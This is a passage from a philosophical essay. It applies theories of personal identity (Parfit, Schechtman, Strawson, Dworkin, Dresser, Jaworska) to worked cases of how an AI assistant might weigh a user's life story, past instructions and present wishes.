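where continuity is 1 for every stage of an ordinary life and λ, between 0 and 1, is the importance of continuity relative to connectedness. With λ at 0.5, Ruth at sixty-five has a weight of 0.65 and the flat still wins, but only by 14.4 to 13.6. The book wins once λ is above about 0.64. Parfit said that neither relation matters more than the other and that there could be no exact answer about their relative importance. That is a reasonable thing for a philosopher to say, but in a case as close as Ruth's it would leave the assistant without a decision.

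### The same choice as part of Ruth's story

Under the narrative approach, the decision depends on what place the book and the flat have in Ruth's understanding of her life. Suppose she has rewritten the book four times, turned down two permanent jobs that would have left no time for writing, and broken off an engagement the month her fiancé found them a house.

She might see the book as her life's unfinished work, for which she gave up the jobs and the engagement. Her life story would then favor the book, because spending the money on a flat now would mean abandoning the manuscript just when she could finish it. But she might instead say that she used writing to avoid a settled life, going back to the manuscript whenever one came within reach. Her story would then favor the flat, because another year of leave would continue the avoidance.

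Both accounts fit the same events in the same order, so Schechtman's reality constraint rules out neither, though it would rule out a story in which a publisher had already accepted the book. The articulation constraint doesn't help either, since Ruth could explain her past decisions well on both accounts. And if the right decision depends on which account she holds, an AI that nudged her from one to the other would change the right decision.

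The difficulty is worse if the meaning of Ruth's past depends partly on what she does next. In *Teleology, Narrative, and Death*, Altshuler (2015) quotes Anthony Rudd, who defends the narrative view, as saying that the significance he sees in his past depends in part on what he is "aiming to achieve in the future". If Ruth takes the leave and finishes the book, the broken engagement may well look like a sacrifice for it. If she buys the flat and is happy there, the engagement may look like one more escape. An assistant that uses her story to work out what she should do next may therefore find that the story can't be settled until she has decided.

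The narrative view also supplies no weights. Suppose Ruth says that the book is her life's work and that she is sick of rented rooms. Both wishes have a place in her story, but Schechtman's account doesn't determine how much of one is worth how much of the other. The account does allow something to belong to a person more or less fully, but this is a poor source of weights because ownership and importance are different things. Ruth's liking for strong coffee may be entirely her own, and it still shouldn't count for much against a home.

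The story also doesn't indicate how large the benefits are. If Ruth were about to become homeless, the benefit of the flat now might be 80 instead of 8, and most people would want her to take the flat even if the book was her life's work. A supporter of the narrative view can agree, but only by relying on something besides the story.

### Whether all links should count alike

A theorist who weights by connectedness can count some kinds of link for more than others. Ahmed notes that Parfit considered giving more weight to distinctive connections, and Ahmed's own version allows character traits to count for more than some memories. Connectedness weighting can therefore count Ruth's giving up the book as a bigger break than her forgetting what she had for lunch, even if it seems to miss what matters about her by treating both as the same sort of broken link.

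This can change the decision. Suppose three-quarters of the links from Ruth now are memories, and a tenth of those will survive for twenty years. The other quarter are traits and long-term aims, and nine-tenths of those will survive. If every link counts equally, her connectedness to herself at sixty-five is (0.75 × 0.1) + (0.25 × 0.9) = 0.3, the figure in the table. If traits and aims get more than about 81% of the weight, her connectedness rises above 0.75 and the decision favors the book. So the reply works, but someone now has to decide how much each kind of link matters.

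Ruth's story could help with that, as long as she had settled on one. If the book is her life's work, her lasting ambition to finish it is perhaps the most important link between the two stages, but if writing was a means of avoidance, that ambition looks more like a bad habit that happens to have lasted. Combining the two approaches this way would give the assistant numbers, but they would be as uncertain as the story they were based on.

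Ahmed makes a different objection, that following the weights can leave a person worse off by her own standards. Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, when both days are some way off, she values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday, so she gives up 20 units on Wednesday for 30 more on Thursday. She now expects 40 on Wednesday and 90 on Thursday. By Tuesday, Wednesday is close and she has become impatient. A unit on Thursday is now worth only 0.2 of a unit on Wednesday to her, so she gives up 40 on Thursday for 10 more on Wednesday. She ends up with 50 on each day, when she could have had 60 on each by refusing both trades.

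The numbers are deliberately extreme, but Ahmed argues that connectedness produces the same pattern because different links break at different speeds. Suppose Alice loses half of her remaining memories and a fifth of her remaining character traits each day, and the two kinds of link have equal weight. Looking ahead from today, a unit the day after tomorrow is worth 0.68 of a unit tomorrow, while a unit in three days is worth 0.72 of a unit in two. Most of the fragile links break early, so the discount from one day to the next shrinks as she looks further ahead. Including continuity doesn't remove the problem, because mathematically continuity is just a link that never breaks.

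Ahmed concludes that this kind of discounting is arguably irrational. A defender of Parfit could answer that two people with different priorities can also make trades that leave both worse off without either being irrational, and that Alice on Monday and Alice on Tuesday are a bit like two people. An assistant seems less able to give this answer, since it acts for her on both days and would have made both trades. It could avoid the loss by always calculating from one fixed date, but then Ruth at sixty would be bound by what she cared about at forty-five. Ahmed also considers letting people grow more patient with age in exactly the way that would prevent the loss. He objects that how long someone has lived shouldn't by itself affect how much she cares about her future.

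### Whether the story adds anything

The main objections to the narrative view concern what a story contributes. One is that an accurate story is only what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls a "post hoc overlay" on a unity that already exists. That would help Ruth's assistant, because if her years of writing already have some unity, the assistant could look for it in her diaries and emails without worrying about how she describes it. It might find, for example, that she wrote mostly when somebody was pressing her to settle down.

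Altshuler gives the objection some support. He argues that narrative is important for expressing who someone is when she acts, but doesn't make her who she is. A pianist can play a difficult solo without remembering how she practised it, and the ability seems to belong in her story because it is already part of her. Schechtman gives a similar example of people who lived through the Depression and still save string decades later. She says they would keep the habit even if they forgot every episode from those years, and concludes that the past can affect people through their whole self-understanding without any specific memories. Altshuler wonders whether the example shows only that the past caused a habit, much as a continuity theorist would say.

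He seems to be right about habits and skills. Ruth's ear for a sentence doesn't depend on how she tells her life. But the question the assistant has to answer is different. Even if her diaries prove that she wrote most when people pressed her to settle down, she could reply that the pressure reminded her what she really wanted to do. The pattern doesn't settle what the writing was for, and how Ruth understands that will affect whether she goes on writing. Schechtman's reply, that people's stories change what they do, is strongest here. Schechtman's later work relies less on narration. According to her interview with niin & näin, she compares a person's identity in *Staying Alive* to a piece of music that unfolds over time.

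The other objection is that narrative identity presupposes numerical identity, which means being one and the same individual. This applies to the future as well as the past, because Ruth also wants to know whether she will still exist over the next twenty years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, David DeGrazia accepts a narrative account of what makes someone's traits and actions her own, but admits that narrative identity depends on numerical identity. His criterion for numerical identity is biological.

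The narrative view's dependence on numerical identity limits how much we can claim the view explains, but it hardly affects the view's use in Ruth's case, where nobody doubts who she is. In practice, connectedness weighting also depends on numerical identity. As the entry points out, some psychological connections can hold between different people, who may share beliefs, goals and character traits. A friend who shared Ruth's ideals and loved the same books would have some connectedness to her. Unless the assistant first restricts the sum to stages of Ruth's own life, the friend's interests would count in decisions about Ruth's savings, and might count for more than Ruth's own interests at sixty-five.

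### Defences of Parfit against Schechtman

The published defences of Parfit mostly concern whether his theory is coherent, and only indirectly whether connectedness should set anyone's priorities. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Butler objected to Locke that people can remember only their own experiences, so memory presupposes identity and identity can't consist in memory. Parfit answered with "quasi-memory", a concept he took from Sydney Shoemaker. Someone has a quasi-memory if she seems to remember an experience, somebody had that experience, and the experience caused her apparent memory in the right way. The person who had the experience may be someone else. Ordinary memories are the quasi-memories of one's own experiences.

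Schechtman claims that a memory takes part of its content from the rest of a life. This threatens the remedy, because it's then hard to see how anyone could quasi-remember someone else's experience. *Further thoughts on memory* replies that cases of amnesia and multiple personality cast doubt on her claim. It proposes that the content of a mental state depends instead on how the person is systematically related to her physical and social surroundings. *The Identity of Persons* also defends quasi-memory, along with quasi-belief and quasi-desire, against Schechtman. But it argues that Parfit's continuity leaves out identification, which it considers necessary for being the same person. Ruth could have an unbroken chain of links to the woman who began the book without identifying with her at all.

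Another defence concerns a story of Parfit's that is similar to Nora's. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will one day inherit large estates, which he means to give to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her to think of the man who asks as someone else. Schechtman uses the story against psychological continuity, since the older man could be continuous with the younger one however much his ideals had changed. In *Going Narrative*, Beck rejects her use of it.

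Elsewhere, Beck argues that practical matters are less directly related to personal identity than Schechtman supposes, and that some actions may be a person's own even though she isn't responsible for them. If so, a continuity theorist can say that the older nobleman is the same person and leave open whether his wife should listen to him. This makes continuity easier to defend as a theory of identity but less useful to an assistant that needs to know whose wishes should prevail.

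### What fission shows

Suppose Ruth undergoes the operation Parfit imagined, in which each half of her brain goes into a different body, and there is money for both projects. One of the resulting women finishes the book and the other moves into the flat. On Parfit's view, Ruth's relation to each of them is about as good as ordinary survival.

Connectedness weighting can count both women, because nothing in the formula limits it to one stage at a time. It would value the divided life at 9.2 + 12.8 = 22, much more than either undivided life. This may overvalue the divided life, since Parfit's claim about each relation doesn't imply that having two survivors is nearly twice as good as having one. The problem doesn't arise in an ordinary life, but it suggests that adding up benefits across stages needs a justification beyond the importance of connectedness.

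A narrative theorist has to say whose story the first forty-five years belong to. Altshuler describes one possible answer, that a person is a whole life directed towards an end. The two women have different ends, so they are different people, but both lives include Ruth's early years. The broken engagement could then be a sacrifice in one life and an escape in the other. This answer works well for what the events mean. But when both women say "I began this book at twenty-nine", the reality constraint requires the statement to be true, and its truth depends on numerical identity. DeGrazia's admission therefore matters in the fission case in a way it did not for Ruth's ordinary choice.

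Schechtman once dismissed fission cases altogether, arguing that two people can't share a memory and so can't share a past. *Narrative Identity and Diachronic Self-Knowledge* reports her argument with approval. *Further thoughts on memory* argues in the opposite direction, treating the possibility of fission as evidence that one person could quasi-remember another's experiences. Schechtman's objection seems weaker against fission than against a single implanted memory, because each survivor would receive Ruth's whole psychology, including everything that gave the memory its content.

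By 2014 Schechtman had a different answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. If fission were very rare, neither survivor would be Ruth, because Ruth's family, friends, employer and bank would treat the two of them so differently from how they had treated her. If it happened all the time, the survivors would be living a different form of life, and our conditions for being the same person wouldn't apply to them. According to the entry, it is hard to choose between this view and Parfit's because they start from different questions. Parfit asks what would matter to Ruth as she faced the operation, and Schechtman asks how other people would treat the women who woke up from it.

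## Testimony and clinical cases that test the narrative view

The comparison between the book and the flat assumed that Ruth has a story about her life, or could produce one if asked. Strawson says he has no such story. In *Against Narrativity*, his philosophical argument depends heavily on a report of how he experiences his own life.

Strawson rejects two claims. The psychological Narrativity thesis is that human beings ordinarily experience their lives as a story, or at least as a collection of stories. The ethical Narrativity thesis is that this is good, and that a well-lived life or full personhood requires it. Someone could accept either claim without the other. The hero of Sartre's novel *La nausée* thinks people can't help turning their lives into stories but would be better off if they didn't. Plutarch seems to have thought that not everyone does this naturally but everyone should.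 Strawson believes most academics accept both claims. He worries that the ethical one needlessly distresses people who don't fit it, and that it could do harm in psychotherapy.

### A life without a story

Strawson separates the human being, who lasts from birth to death, from the self that a person experiences herself to be at a given moment. Henry James once described an early book of his as the work of someone else, a rich relation who still let him claim "a shy fourth cousinship". James knew that he had written the book, but he didn't feel that the self now looking at it was the self that had written it.

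Strawson calls people Diachronic if they naturally feel that their present self already existed long ago and will still exist many years from now, and Episodic if they don't. He considers himself Episodic. He knows the facts of his past and remembers some of it from the inside, such as falling out of a boat and seeing the water rush toward him, but he doesn't feel that this happened to the self who is now remembering it. He reports "absolutely no sense of my life as a narrative with form", and he puts his concern for his own future at the low end of the normal range. He cares about how he is now, and his past matters to him only because it shaped that.

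The division isn't sharp. An Episodic may still experience an embarrassing memory as his own and cringe at it, or dread his own death. Strawson assumes that genes largely determine whether a person is Episodic and that Episodics may be the less common type, but he offers no evidence for either.

Strawson's case is awkward for connectedness weighting as well as for the narrative view. He says he has a good grasp of his own personality. If that personality has stayed much the same for thirty years, his connectedness to his earlier self may be high, and the formula would give that self's wishes a lot of weight even though he feels no link to it.

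Strawson distinguishes four traits of a narrative outlook. The columns for Dennett and Schechtman show what he takes each of them to include in a narrative life, and the last column shows how he describes himself.

| Trait | Meaning | Dennett | Schechtman | Strawson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diachronic outlook | Experiencing the self as there in the further past and future | Yes | Yes | No |
| Form-finding | Looking for large-scale unity or pattern in one's life | Yes | Yes | No |
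| Story-telling | Seeing one's life as fitting some recognised kind of story | Yes | Yes | No |
| Revision | Falsifying the past without realising it | Yes | Not required, and never on a significant scale | No |

Story-telling is one kind of form-finding, so nobody can have the first without the second. Otherwise, Strawson thinks almost any combination of traits is possible. An Episodic might even search for a pattern in her life because she feels so little connection to her past.

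His reading of Schechtman is strict. It relies on a 1996 sentence that requires people to think of their lives as conventional, linear narratives, and he admits in a footnote that her book also contains weaker versions of this requirement. She would probably not accept that she demands story-telling in his sense, since she holds that most of a self-narrative goes unspoken.

### Whether retelling leads away from the truth

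Strawson counts a changed account as revision only if the new version is false and the person believes it. His example is John Dean, who testified from memory at the Watergate hearings about his conversations with President Nixon. When the missing tapes turned up, they showed that Dean had been right about each person's basic position but wrong about what people had said. Strawson sees no sign that pride or shame caused the mistakes. He thinks nearly all narrative people revise to some extent but that they don't have to, so he allows that the ethical thesis survives this objection.

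He then goes further, citing research on the physiology of memory to argue that every conscious recall of an event alters the memory, so the more you tell your life story, the further "you risk moving away from accurate self-understanding". If he is right, an assistant that invited Ruth to talk about her book every evening would gradually make her understanding of herself less accurate.

Strawson's conclusion doesn't follow from his evidence, because a memory can change without becoming less accurate. Someone who keeps going over an old quarrel may eventually notice her own part in it. A few pages earlier, Strawson says that memory can edit and reorder events without falsifying them, and that in some people it is fundamentally non-distorting. Mackenzie and Poltera add that nobody has access to her past without interpreting it, so retelling has no uninterpreted version to spoil, though they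 still think people can tell accurate memories from false ones. How much retelling changes memories, and whether it makes them more or less accurate, is a question for experiments. Strawson offers only an impression that people who recount their days with great gusto are moving away from the truth.

### Elyn Saks's memoir

Mackenzie and Poltera's main reply to Strawson is the case of Elyn Saks, a professor of law and psychiatry who has schizophrenia. She lost the sense of her life as a connected story and suffered terribly. She earned a master's degree in philosophy at Oxford and a law degree at Yale while in and out of psychiatric hospitals, and described her illness in a 2007 memoir, *The Centre Cannot Hold*. In her psychotic episodes, she writes, "Random moments of time follow one another", and nothing puts them together in a way that makes sense. Every sight, sound and thought comes at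 her with equal force. One recurring delusion was that she had killed thousands of people with her thoughts.

Mackenzie and Poltera call this genuinely Episodic experience, and use it to question whether Strawson's description of himself is coherent. His Episodic can say "I", carry out long-term intentions and recall what he has done, all of which require the sense of temporal order that Saks lost when she was ill. They find it especially hard to make sense of his suggestion that some Episodics experience the self as lasting about a second. They also doubt that friendship is possible without a sense of shared history, and point out that Saks struggled to keep friends partly because she felt cut off from her own past. Strawson had cited Montaigne, who complained of a grotesquely bad memory but thought he was better at friendship than at anything else. Mackenzie and Poltera also take Saks's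 suffering as support for the ethical thesis.

Mackenzie and Poltera defend using an illness as evidence about healthy people. They argue that cognitive neuropsychologists routinely learn how the mind normally works by studying what happens when it fails, and that Strawson gives no criteria for telling a healthy Episodic life from a pathological one. Both points are fair, but a deficit is most informative when the patient has lost one ability and kept the rest, and Saks lost several at once. She couldn't filter out irrelevant sounds, tell delusions from facts or feel that her actions were her own, and any of these could account for her misery. Strawson reports none of these problems. The case does suggest that people need to connect the last few minutes with the next few. Strawson apparently can do that, but he lacks a felt link across decades, and Saks's memoir is poor evidence that everyone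 needs one.

In 2007 Strawson conceded that Episodic experience may accompany depression or dissociation. He added that this could be true of naturally Diachronic people, and that becoming more Diachronic might be the symptom in an Episodic person. Mackenzie and Poltera complain that he doesn't argue for this. To support their own argument, though, they would need a case in which someone with no other disorder was harmed by being Episodic.

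The memoir is much better evidence that having a story helped Saks. For years she thought medication undermined her authentic self. She managed her illness better once she accepted that schizophrenia was part of who she was and that the drugs allowed her to be the person she wanted to be. Psychotherapy helped her reach this view. Strawson thinks therapy can work without any narrative, by leaving the patient with an "assorted basketful of understandings" about how early experiences produced present anxieties. That may well be true of him. If each of them is right about their own case, the ethical thesis is true of some people but not everyone.

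### The story a person denies having

A defender of the narrative view could give a quicker reply: Strawson has a story and hasn't noticed it. He anticipates this and calls the result a stand-off. He agrees that his past formed him, but says it doesn't follow that he has to understand himself historically.

It matters a great deal whether such unnoticed stories exist. Mackenzie and Poltera describe self-narratives as implicit structures that organise experience. In *Narrative self-shaping*, Hutto finds that Schechtman and Anthony Rudd both appeal to implicit narrating at a crucial point in their replies to Strawson. He objects that nobody has given a substantive account of what implicit narrating is, and that without one there is no reason to believe it occurs.

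The thesis that people live their lives as narratives can easily become trivial. If thinking ahead and doing things in the right order counts as narrating, then making coffee is a narrative and everybody lives narratively. But some people may not narrate their lives if narrating takes more than that. Schechtman's weak sense of having a life-narrative is close to trivial because it requires only implicit knowledge of one's past. Strawson surely has a life-narrative in this sense, since he knows where he works and what he has promised to do.

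A story this thin would be of little use to an assistant. It would include the four drafts of Ruth's book and her broken engagement, but not whether they amounted to devotion or avoidance, and the choice between the book and the flat depended on that. Only a richer story contains such connections, and some people may not have one. An assistant built on the assumption that everyone has an implicit story could also do damage, because it would probably find one in anybody's messages and could then treat the user's denial as a sign that the story was deeply implicit.

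### Two replies from 2024

Lukić (2024), in *Can Narratoscepticism Be a Valid Alternative?*, objects that Strawson's evidence consists of himself and some dead writers. Lukić suggests that people may become Episodic through trauma, when looking back is painful and the future seems to hold nothing, or through a consumerist ideology in which only the present matters. He also compares Episodics to psychopaths, who make up less than 1% of the population, and argues that philosophers don't rewrite ethics for them. He concludes that Strawson's argument at most limits the psychological thesis.

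Strawson wanted in large part to limit the narrative thesis. If the thesis is about how all healthy people experience their lives, a few healthy exceptions would make it false. Trauma may explain why some people are Episodic, but Lukić has no evidence that it explains why Strawson is. The comparison with psychopaths works only if Episodics are rare and have something wrong with them, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

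Mark Robert Taylor (2024), in *Spectator to One's Own Life*, also objects that Strawson's case rests on self-report. He argues that a life without a Diachronic outlook would probably be psychologically fragmented and would certainly lack the capacity for integrity. The second charge is more serious, since integrity seems to require standing by commitments over time. However, Mackenzie and Poltera report Strawson's claim that an Episodic can feel responsible for what he did in the past and obliged to keep his promises without feeling that his present self was there. A person could perhaps keep a commitment much as an honest heir pays a debt he didn't run up. Whether that counts as integrity depends partly on how the word is defined, but an Episodic who reliably kept his promises would be no worse for the people relying on him.

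### People whom the constraints shut out

Saks's case also challenges Schechtman's view. Schechtman's reality constraint rules out the mass-murder delusion, as it should, but in 1996 she added that such delusions interfere with personhood and diminish it. Plantikow argues that this treats reality as self-evident and overlooks the interpretation involved in deciding what is intelligible. Those who do the interpreting have often misjudged people with psychiatric disabilities. Saks's hospital records described her as mentally retarded, and an assistant that checked her account of herself against those records would have had to rate it as less reliable.

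Mackenzie and Poltera keep the reality constraint but distinguish the content of a delusion from the fact that someone has it. Saks had killed nobody, so the killings don't belong in her story, but her delusions do, and her view of herself became accurate only when she included them. They also want to relax the demand for coherence, so that a self-narrative can be a collection of overlapping and conflicting fragments, provided that it gives the person some sense of acting for herself and of continuing over time, and helps her make sense of her experiences. Many people with severe mental illness would meet this standard, though not someone whose sense of self has broken down altogether.

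Schechtman's later view, on which a basic person doesn't need to narrate, greatly weakens the complaint about personhood, but it helps less with deciding how far to rely on what somebody says. Suppose that Saks, during the years when she believed the drugs undermined her authentic self, had told an assistant to stop reordering them. She could have explained why, and a belief about authenticity isn't a factual error, so her instruction would apparently have met both of Schechtman's constraints. She later rejected the belief behind it. The constraints may therefore be too strict about some people's stories and still fail to rule out the mistakes that matter most.

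### Margo's directive

Dementia tests the narrative view in a different way, because a person may still enjoy her life after she can no longer think about it as a whole. As a medical student, the neurosurgeon Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) recounts that she painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order and didn't seem to remember anyone's name. Firlik thought she was "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known.

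The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin later imagined that Margo had signed an advance directive years earlier, a document that sets out how others should treat her if she can no longer decide for herself. In it, she refused life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. If she now gets pneumonia, should her doctors let her die?

*Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin, 1986) argues that the choices a person made before developing serious dementia keep their authority afterwards, which Dworkin calls precedent autonomy. Dworkin starts by asking why anyone should respect another person's bad decisions. He rejects the answer that people usually know best what is good for them, because respect for autonomy also protects smokers who think they ought to stop and patients who knowingly give up treatment so that others can have it. He argues instead that autonomy allows people to shape their lives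 according to their own character and convictions. Someone with serious dementia can no longer do this, so her present wishes don't have the authority of an autonomous choice, although she is still entitled to care that serves her interests.

Dworkin supports this view with the case of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he begs while he is in his right mind, his doctors should give him the blood, because his plea is a new exercise of his autonomy. But if the accident that made him need blood has also deranged him, his plea doesn't cancel the document. Dworkin admits that the consequences for dementia are "austere", since respecting a patient's autonomy can mean refusing treatment that she pleads for, and he accepts that people may be unable to go through with the refusal.

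Dworkin also denies that kindness favours treating Margo. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, he distinguishes experiential interests, in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, in having the things one values come about. For example, a sailor may want his wooden boat to survive, and it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after his death. Margo's interest in not ending her life with dementia would be a critical interest, and Dworkin thinks she still has it.

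This goes further than Schechtman's view, because it lets a person who can judge her life as a whole decide for the years when she no longer can. It also assumes that she cared about her life as a whole. Strawson says he is completely uninterested in what he has made of his life. If Strawson signed a directive, Dworkin would presumably still honour it, since he thinks autonomy protects even people who make little use of it. But if Strawson never thought his life had a shape, it would be hard to claim that treating him in a contented old age had spoiled it.

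### Serving the patient who is there now

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, has opposed Dworkin's position since the 1980s. The encyclopedia entry attributes two arguments to her 1986 article. The first is that decisions can affect only the present and the future, so it is pointless to serve interests the patient no longer has. Dworkin answers this with the example of the sailor's boat. The other argument uses Parfit's psychological theory of identity. If dementia has destroyed enough of the psychological links between the woman who signed the directive and the current patient, they are different people, and the first had no right to make decisions about the second's life.

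The argument from identity is hard to limit to advance directives. If Margo is a new person, it isn't clear why she should be entitled to the old Margo's pension. Dementia also tends to come on gradually, so each week may be strongly connected to the next, and Parfit's overlapping chain might never break. Dresser's practical conclusions don't depend on this argument. Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, holds that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy and participate in her life. Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, adds that the duty to safeguard people with disabilities supports limits on what directives can control.

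Jeff McMahan instead accepts that the same individual persists through Alzheimer's disease, but argues that two stages of her life should have less concern for each other as the psychological links between them weaken. Connectedness weighting rests on the same idea, which gives the earlier Margo a rather slight stake in the present Margo's life. Weak connection doesn't determine whose interests should prevail, so McMahan relies on further judgments. He sides with the earlier person in a conflict like this one because she was rational and autonomous, because her interests belong to the longer and more unified part of the life, and because he doubts that a severely demented patient has a strong interest in living on.

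David DeGrazia suggested that strong concern for herself in the years of dementia would be warranted after all if the earlier Margo had seen those years as a true stage in her life story. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on advance directives, objects that this makes rational concern for one's future partly a matter of choice. Someone who wrote a stranger into her life story wouldn't gain a self-interested reason to care about him. The objection also applies to using Ruth's story to set how much each of her psychological links should count, because a change in how she told her life would then change how much her later self mattered.

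In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) takes a position between Dworkin's and Dresser's. She accepts much of Dworkin's reasoning but disputes his premise that patients with dementia can no longer form critical interests. By destroying short-term memory, Alzheimer's disease can ruin a patient's ability to work out how to act on her values without ruining her ability to hold them. A woman may once have valued her independence so highly that she asked not to be kept alive without it, but now her family matters to her and independence no longer does. On Jaworska's view, her carers should help her act on what she values now.

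According to Carter's summary of Jaworska, a person values something, rather than merely wanting it, when she thinks she is right to value it, her sense of her own worth is tied to it, and it matters to her even if she won't experience it. Firlik's description shows that Margo was happy, but not whether she valued her painting in this way. Jaworska argues in unpublished work that even without such valuing, a patient's interest in staying alive can outweigh a serious earlier wish to protect her life story, because a period of senility at the end can do only limited damage to a life that has otherwise gone well.

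Carter imagines Dworkin replying that values formed under dementia aren't genuine, just as nobody would want to be held to convictions she had expressed on a hallucinogen. She rejects this reply, arguing that illness, bereavement and world events upset people's plans so often that coherence over a whole life can't be the test of authenticity, and she would overrule Margo's directive. *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* reaches a similar conclusion by treating dementia as a transformative experience that produces legitimate new preferences. According to the paper, philosophers mostly favour the directive and clinicians favour the patient's present wishes, but Jaworska's and Carter's positions suggest that philosophers are more divided.

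### Nora's old instructions

None of these writers discusses AI assistants, but their views imply clear answers about Nora. At forty-one she is competent, and her request for the savings resembles the Jehovah's Witness's plea for blood when he is in his right mind. So even Dworkin, who gives old instructions more authority than the others do, would apparently release the money. A defender of the savings plan could reply that people should be freer to bind themselves when less is at stake, and that Nora would only be frustrated without her savings, while the Witness would die without blood.

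Suppose Nora, at seventy, tells her assistant not to connect her calls to old friends if she ever develops dementia, because she would hate them to hear her in that state. At eighty she has dementia. Every afternoon she asks to ring her friend Elsie, and the calls make her happy.

On Dworkin's view, respect for Nora's autonomy requires the assistant to refuse, as long as she made the decision while competent, with these circumstances in mind, and didn't reverse it while she still could. He requires an actual decision. If Nora had never given the instruction, the assistant could not construct one from ten years of messages that showed how proud she was, however accurately it could predict her choices. Such a prediction might be evidence of what was good for her, but it would not have the authority of a choice she had made. He also thinks autonomy depends on a person's general capacity to run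 her life, so the assistant could not assess its loss one request at a time. It would need to judge that Nora could no longer run her life, and if it was wrong, it would be overruling a competent woman.

Dresser's reasoning favours connecting the calls, because the person they affect is Nora as she is now, and she enjoys them. On Jaworska's view, the assistant should find out what the calls mean to her. If Nora thinks a good friend ought to ring, feels ashamed when she has forgotten, and would want Elsie to have company even if somebody else provided it, then she still values the friendship and the assistant should help her keep it up. If she just likes hearing a familiar voice, her interest may be only experiential, but the harm to her earlier self is also modest. Connectedness weighting gives the most weight to her dread of embarrassment if the reference stage is Nora at seventy, and to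 her pleasure in the calls if it is Nora at eighty.

Connecting the calls seems right, because they do little damage to anything Nora cared about and someone can stop them if Elsie is upset. The case for following the old instruction would be much stronger if Nora had forbidden the assistant to give away her savings and a persuasive stranger had now talked her into asking it to do so.

### How far one case can reach

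A single credible Episodic is enough to refute the claim that everyone experiences life as a story. Strawson describes himself as one, and he quotes the writer Goronwy Rees, who was bewildered that other people believed they had a personality with a continuous history. But testimony is much weaker evidence against the claim that everyone has a story without being aware of it. Strawson admits that his denial that he revises his past is the most vulnerable part of his self-description, because nobody notices themselves doing it. Nobody would notice implicit narrating either, if it exists.

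Saks's recovery is likewise a good counterexample to the idea that telling one's life can only do harm. But it is weak evidence against Strawson's guess that explicit self-narration "almost always" does more harm than good, since that allows for exceptions. Settling the question would require some idea of how many people self-narration helps and how many it harms.

These cases also don't show how common each outlook is. Strawson thinks Episodics may be a minority and Lukić thinks they are very few, but neither offers a count, and writers who publish accounts of their inner lives are not a representative sample. Margo's directive is fictional, so her case can show what Dworkin's principles commit him to, but not how many people with dementia would disown instructions they had signed earlier. An assistant therefore can't assume that a new user has a life story, or that she would want it consulted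 if she did.

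## Should an assistant serve the story its user tells?

Suppose a user does have a life story and tells it to her assistant clearly. The assistant still has to know what to do with the story when she asks for something. The philosophers' views suggest at least four policies:

- Deference. The assistant takes the story as she tells it and does whatever fits it best.
- Correction. The assistant does whatever best fits a version of the story that it has checked against the facts and other people's accounts of her.
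- Authorship. The assistant doesn't aim at any particular story. It follows her present instructions about what belongs in her story, and it protects her ability to tell and revise it. That includes protecting her records, her contact with other people and her chances to change her mind.
- Evidence. The assistant aims at what she values, and treats the story as one sign of this among others, such as her choices and complaints.

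Deference to the user's story follows most directly from the narrative self-constitution view. On that view, an assistant that used a different account of the user's life would arguably be serving someone else. Deference also makes the assistant predictable, because the user knows which account it is using.

The best argument for correcting a user's story is that people want to base their plans on facts. If Nora wrongly believed that she owned the village house, she wouldn't want her assistant to spend her savings on a new roof for it. Other people can also supply facts that no record contains. Her brother may remember that she hated the village until their mother fell ill.

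Authorship is attractive because nobody knows which version of a story will last. Ruth may see her book as her life's work this year and as an escape from life next year. An assistant that leaves both readings open to her doesn't have to guess which one will last, and a mistake in her current story needn't become permanent.

The evidence policy allows for people often describing themselves as they would like to be. A man who says his family comes first but works every weekend has told his assistant something about his ideals, but his diary is evidence too. AI systems can already learn a fair amount about people's values. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describes a study in which 63.6% of an AI's estimates of how strongly participants held various values were within one point of the participants' own ratings, though the correlation was only moderate,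 at about 0.58.

### Five users

Consider five invented users, each of whom asks for something that depends on their story, or on their lack of one.

Dan says he has never finished anything and asks his assistant to turn down a place on a nursing course. He did drop out of two courses in his twenties. He also nursed his father for six years, until his father died, and he applied for this course himself.

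Mia's partner has told her for eight years that she is hopeless with money and that her sister looks down on her. She now states both as facts. She asks her assistant to pay her salary into his account and block her sister's calls.

Leo says he secretly wrote the program that made a former employer rich. Records show that he worked in the employer's warehouse for four months, a year after the program went on sale. He wants to withdraw his pension to pay for a lawsuit.

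Peter played jazz for twenty years, then joined a strict religious community. He says his earlier life was a waste and wants the assistant to delete every recording of it.

Iris, who is Episodic in Strawson's sense, has no life story and doesn't want one. She asks which of two flats she should rent.

| | Deference | Correction | Authorship | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan (self-belittling story) | Turns down the place | Disputes "never finished anything" and keeps the place open | Mentions his father, offers to wait, and turns down the place if he insists | Advises him to accept |
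| Mia (story imposed by her partner) | Pays the partner and blocks the sister | Disputes the claim about money, but may believe the partner about the sister | Explains its worries and tries to keep both changes easy to undo | Gives the story little weight and advises against both |
| Leo (grandiose false story) | Withdraws the pension | Shows him the records and won't act on the claim | Delays, then probably withdraws the pension | Advises against suing |
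| Peter (convert) | Deletes the recordings | Finds no factual error, but may side with his old bandmates | Asks him to wait a month, then deletes them | May let twenty years of music outweigh a few months of faith |
| Iris (no life story) | Has nothing to go on | May build a story she doesn't have | Follows her instructions but can't help her choose | Suggests the quieter flat, because she has often complained of noise |

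Deference does badly for everyone except Peter, and even he might regret an instant deletion. Each of the other policies also handles at least one case badly.

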